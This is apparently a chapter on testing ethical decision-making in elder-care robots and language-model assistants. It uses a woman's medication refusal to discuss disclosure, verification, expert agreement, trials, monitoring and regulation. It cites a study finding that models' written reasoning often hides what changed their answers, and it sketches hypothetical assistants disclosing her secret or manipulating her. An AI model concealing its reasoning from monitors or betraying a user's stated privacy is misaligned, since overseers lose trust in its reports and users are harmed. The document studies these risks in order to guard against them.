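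This design brings ethics into ordinary choices that a checking layer might never flag, such as whether to leave a patient alone in order to recharge. However, nothing independent checks the result. If the microphone misses the woman's "no", the scores will be wrong, and the principle that uses them cannot detect the error. Because every action goes through the same comparison, a change meant for one behavior can also affect others. If an engineer makes reminders more punctual by raising the score for keeping commitments, the robot may start letting its battery run down. A designer can keep the planner and add a small separate check on outgoing messages.

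### A language model trained on written principles

A language-model assistant has no table of duties. Its developer trains the model partly on written principles, the manufacturer of the care device adds instructions, and software inserts the user's profile into the model's input. The model then writes a reply or uses a tool such as e-mail.

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish their principles. In its January 2026 constitution for its model Claude, Anthropic tells Claude to respect a user's right to make decisions about her own life and to care about her long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic. If she wants help with something legal that endangers only her, Claude should weigh her welfare against her autonomy and generally lean towards autonomy. Anthropic mostly relies on Claude's judgement and reserves absolute prohibitions for extreme cases, such as help with weapons that could kill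 large numbers of people.

OpenAI first published its Model Spec in 2024 and had revised it several times by December 2025. The company wants to give users as much autonomy as safety allows, and it says an assistant that acts through tools should stay within limits its user has agreed to. The Model Spec also ranks instructions, with OpenAI's first, then those of the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's.

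Both documents support letting the woman decide whether to take the tablet, but they are less clear about whether the assistant should tell her daughter. Suppose the manufacturer has told the assistant to report missed doses to a family contact, and the woman asks it not to. Under the Model Spec, the manufacturer is a developer, so its instruction would normally outrank hers. Anthropic also lets companies adjust Claude's behaviour, but they may not turn it against users, for instance by making it violate their privacy illegally. Whether a report she agreed to last year would count as turning it against her is open to interpretation. The manufacturer should settle this in its instructions by stating that her latest request about disclosure takes precedence.

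Suppose the daughter e-mails, "Did Mum take her tablet?" The assistant receives this question together with the manufacturer's instructions, a profile that ranks privacy high and the woman's request. It might reply that it does not discuss her mother's medicines. It might also write, "She's fine, she just skipped it tonight", a natural reply to a worried relative. An investigator can read the full input and the reply, and can run the same input again, but cannot identify a step at which the model applied a privacy rule or failed to.

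Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but that text is not a reliable record of how they reached the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) put hints into questions. When a hint changed the answer, the written reasoning mentioned it 25 per cent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek R1. Newer models may do better, but a designer would have to test that.

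Written principles therefore work differently from rules that a program executes. A program with the rule "when the user declines a dose, tell nobody" blocks the message every time it registers a refusal. Training on a principle only makes some replies more likely, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its models do not fully follow the Model Spec. However, a model can apply a principle to requests that nobody foresaw. If the woman adds, "and don't let on to Susan either", a model will probably apply the principle to Susan too, whereas a rule that mentions only the daughter does not cover her. A device can combine the two by having a model interpret what the woman wants and an ordinary program block any message to a person she has not approved.

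### Checking the rules formally

The first test can be run without a robot or a user. It uses a model checker, which is software that explores every state another program can reach and looks for one that breaks a stated requirement. Bremner and colleagues used one to give their decision module every combination of inputs and check, for example, that the module never chose a task that left the human in more danger than an available alternative.

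| Tasks compared | States explored | Time for each requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1,192 | 43 to 52 seconds |
| Three, with every combination of inputs | Not completed | Stopped after a week |
| Three, with added assumptions | 1,708,076 | 64 to 76 hours |

The added assumptions were that comparisons are consistent, so that if task A is safer than B and B is safer than C, A is safer than C. Without them, the checker quickly found cases in which the module chose no task because none was better than all the others. The assumptions are reasonable for distances between objects in a room. They are less reasonable for ethical scores, since the three-clause principle from GenEth, the Andersons' learning program, can rank actions inconsistently. A device that used such a principle might choose no action in a situation that the proof assumed could not occur.

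Adding even one task made the check far slower. Bremner and colleagues consider three tasks sufficient because the planner adds three, but the robot compared five in the trial described above. A small device is easier to check. If its rule on messages depends on six yes-or-no facts, such as whether the woman has refused and whether she has agreed to reports, there are only 64 combinations, and a computer can check them all immediately.

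A successful check shows only that the module follows its rules given the information it has. The information could still be false or the rules bad, so a module whose rules required it to report every refusal to the daughter could pass. A model checker also can't explore every conversation with a large language model, but it can check the program that blocks the language model's outgoing messages. This is another reason to keep that program separate and simple.

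### Comparing decisions with expert judgements

Formal checking takes the rules as given, so people have to judge whether the rules produce acceptable results. In their 2014 paper on GenEth, a program that learns ethical principles, the Andersons gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions about dilemmas in four domains. The ethicists' answers matched those given by the program's learned principles in 123 of 140 cases, or 88 per cent.

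This is a good result for a first test, but one of the five ethicists worked on the project, and some questions drew on cases the program had learned from. An independent test might have produced less agreement. The average also doesn't show which answers the ethicists disputed. Seventeen disagreements about minor questions would matter less than seventeen about competent patients who refuse medicine. A designer should therefore report agreement for each kind of case, along with how often the experts agree with one another.

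In the abstract of their 2018 paper, Anderson and colleagues expect experts to reach a consensus in many areas because people agree more readily about how machines should treat them than about how people should treat each other. This is plausible for physical force but less convincing for minor disclosures, since respondents to the American survey about a patient refusing medicine disagreed about them.

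Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) built an ethical governor whose "character" designers can adjust to suit the setting. They tested it on a simulated medication reminder and had two ethicists rate its decisions. Two raters are too few to show how widely experts would accept the decisions. The simulated resident acknowledges the reminder and then skips the dose without openly refusing, so the ratings don't cover a case like the woman's.

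Expert agreement is evidence about the cases the experts saw. For the tablet, those cases should include refusals that differ in only one respect, such as how serious a missed dose would be or whether the user has asked for silence.

### Asking a language model the same question twice

A program with fixed rules always gives the same answer to the same inputs, but a language model may not. Rewording a question can also change the model's answer, even if the situation is the same. If a model agrees with experts on one version of a question, that is therefore weak evidence that it will agree with them on another.

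Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, tested whether language models were consistent within a single ethical theory, using duty-based ethics, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. They wrote three versions of a question for each scenario and theory. They translated each answer into logical statements, with help from another language model and human annotators, and checked pairs of answers for contradictions. The share of contradictory pairs ranged from almost none to 78 per cent, depending on the theory and scenario.

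The highest figure, 78 per cent, should be treated with caution because it may rest on very few comparisons. Three answers produce only three pairs, so it could mean as few as seven contradictory pairs out of nine. The versions also differed slightly in the moral tension they raised, so some of the different answers may have been justified. The results show that a model can apply a theory unevenly even when asked to follow it. They do not show how often today's leading assistants contradict themselves, because all three models were small and openly available, with between 7 and 20 billion parameters.

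In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 208 short cases about rare diseases. Each case ended with two medically defensible options that favoured different values, and the models had to answer with a single letter. All 11 models chose justice, which here mostly meant distributing resources equally, more often than any other value, picking it in 57 to 70 per cent of the cases where it was available.

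The value that models chose was strongly associated with whether a committee, a medical team or an individual had to decide in the case. This association was 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.4 counts as large. The association between the chosen value and the model that gave the answer was only 0.07. The table compares the odds of choosing each value with the odds in committee cases, using answers from GPT models only.

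| Value chosen | Medical team decides | Individual decides |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 3.72 times the odds | 5.71 times the odds |
| Beneficence | 3.46 times the odds | 4.23 times the odds |
| Nonmaleficence | No significant difference | No significant difference |

If a model chose autonomy in 40 per cent of committee cases, 5.71 times the odds would mean it chose autonomy in about 79 per cent of individual cases, which is about twice the probability, not 5.71 times.

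Zhao and colleagues interpret this as an "authority bias", but their design cannot establish one because they compared different cases with different decision-makers and did not vary the decision-maker within a case. A committee that allocates a scarce drug faces a different problem from a patient who declines one, so the models may have been responding to the problem rather than to who was deciding. The "individual" category also seems to include both patients and single clinicians, such as a neurologist. GPT-4.1 wrote the cases, and the models had to answer with a single letter, so they could not ask a question or suggest a compromise.

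A designer can run the missing comparison by keeping the woman's refusal the same and changing the rest of the prompt. In one version the designer tells the assistant that it serves her, in another that it serves her care team, and in a third that her family set it up. If only the second and third versions lead to a message to her daughter, the assistant is responding to the framing and not to her request. The designer should also vary the wording of the refusal ("not tonight", "I'll skip it", "leave it, please") and run each version many times, since the same prompt can produce different answers.

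### From simulated evenings to real homes

Simulation lets designers test situations that are rare or dangerous in real life. They can generate thousands of evenings on which the woman refuses, falls asleep, becomes confused or takes the tablet without telling the device. This can reveal faults caused by imperfect sensors, even when the rules are correct. For example, suppose she refuses 26 tablets a year, the device mistakes 2 per cent of refusals for silence, and it sends a message after two hours of silence. The device would then wrongly report her about once every two years, although no rule permits it to report a refusal.

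The results depend on how well the simulated people and rooms match real ones. Bremner and colleagues describe an earlier analysis that modelled a related robot on a simple grid of 25 squares and produced probabilities very different from those in physical experiments. In their own trials, the robot misjudged how long its movements would take and reached the human from the side, not at the predicted point. It still succeeded because it revised its plan about once a second, but a device can't revise a message it has already sent to the daughter.

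Trials with people can show whether users understand the device, whether it interprets them correctly and whether they can stop it. Many studies test something easier. For example, Shim's project page, *Intervening Ethical Governor*, describes interviews in which people aged 60 or older watched videos of simulated interactions and judged the robot's responses. Such interviews can identify an offensive phrase, but they can't show how someone would feel about hearing it every day. A trial in users' homes can show this, but it may run for months without any user becoming suddenly confused.

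The number of trials limits what an absence of failures can prove. Suppose a device makes 300 independent decisions, all typical of ordinary use, with no failures. If its true failure rate were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that still gives the result a 5 per cent chance is the solution of:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

The designer can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 1 per cent. At six decisions a day, the device makes 2,190 decisions a year, so at that rate it could fail about 22 times a year. The designer would need about 6,560 decisions without a failure to show with the same confidence that it fails at most once a year.

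Those figures assume that the decisions are independent. Three hundred rewordings of one refusal are closer to a single test repeated 300 times, because a model that misunderstands the situation may fail on all of them. Failures also differ in seriousness. One message to her daughter would trouble the woman far more than 22 reminders that come five minutes late, so the designer should test disclosures separately. Even if 300 varied refusals produced no disclosure, a company with 10,000 users who each refuse 26 tablets a year could not rule out 2,600 disclosures a year.

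A separate program that blocks unapproved messages helps because its designer can check every combination of its inputs. Trials then need to focus on what the program cannot guarantee, above all whether the device detects a spoken refusal and identifies the recipient correctly.

### Monitoring after release

Some failures will appear only in use. Bremner and colleagues' recorder would let an investigator reconstruct why a device sent a message. They also describe a way to monitor whether the assumptions behind a formal proof still hold while the robot is running. If those assumptions no longer hold, the software can detect this and switch to simpler behaviour. The woman's device, for example, could give basic reminders and send no new messages.

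Monitoring counts some failures much better than others. A wrongly sent message leaves a record, but if the device fails to call for help, there may be no trace unless the woman or a carer reports it. The manufacturer must therefore make it easy for people to report problems, and must follow up on emergencies in which the device did nothing.

The log also creates a privacy problem, because a full record of why the device kept the woman's secret contains the secret. The device can encrypt the detailed log, store it in her home, and send the manufacturer only counts, such as the number of blocked messages. An investigator would see the details with her permission or under a legal power. If her daughter manages the account, the account must not give the daughter access to the log.

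Updates can invalidate earlier test results. A new microphone driver can change which refusals the device detects, and a company that supplies a language model may replace it or revise its principles. The manufacturer should record which versions it tested, rerun the full set of cases before each update reaches users, and keep the old version available. It should also check that nobody has altered the rules stored on the device, since a small change can make helpful behaviour harmful to the user.

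### Standards and law

Four standards are especially relevant to these devices.

| Standard | Edition | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| BS 8611 | 2016, revised 2023 | Guidance on identifying and reducing ethical harms from robots, such as deception and loss of privacy |
| IEEE 7000 | 2021 | A process for turning people's values into design requirements |
| IEEE 7001 | Dated 2021, published 2022 | Measurable levels of transparency for autonomous systems |
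| ISO 13482 | 2014 | Safety requirements for personal care robots |

BS 8611 offers guidance and has no pass-or-fail test. A designer following it would list the daughter learning of the refusal as an ethical hazard, estimate the risk and choose a safeguard. Under IEEE 7000, the designer consults the people affected, ranks the values that emerge and links each one to testable requirements. Conformity shows that the designer followed this process, but the resulting rules may still be wrong.

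IEEE 7001 is more specific about what a device has to reveal. It defines levels of disclosure from 0 to 5 for several groups, including users and accident investigators. At the higher user levels, the woman could ask why the device had just done something and what it would do in a given situation, such as another refusal tomorrow.

ISO 13482 covers mobile servant robots, robots that physically assist people and robots that carry them, but not medical devices. It deals mainly with injury, including injury caused by a robot's wrong decisions, so a robot could meet its requirements and still tell the daughter everything about its user. ISO has been preparing a new edition that covers service robots more broadly, so a manufacturer should check which edition is in force before seeking certification.

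These standards are voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract requires them, but the European Union's AI Act is binding. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies if the system materially distorts the person's behaviour, intentionally or not, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm to that person or someone else. Fines can reach 35 million euros or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

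An assistant that used an old man's failing memory to sell him a dangerous supplement could fall under the ban in Article 5. A robot that cried until the woman took a tablet that was good for her would also be exploiting a vulnerability, her attachment to it, but a court might find no significant harm. A designer who wants to prevent such manipulation cannot rely on Article 5 and needs to build a rule against manipulation into the device.

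In the EU, software or a robot that its manufacturer intends for a medical purpose may also fall under the Medical Device Regulation, which requires clinical evidence and monitoring after sale. The AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, with starting dates that depend on the type of product. A new Product Liability Directive expressly includes software and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It allows an injured person to claim compensation for harm caused by a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was careless. If a device fails to call for help after a fall, its test records and logs could therefore become evidence in court.
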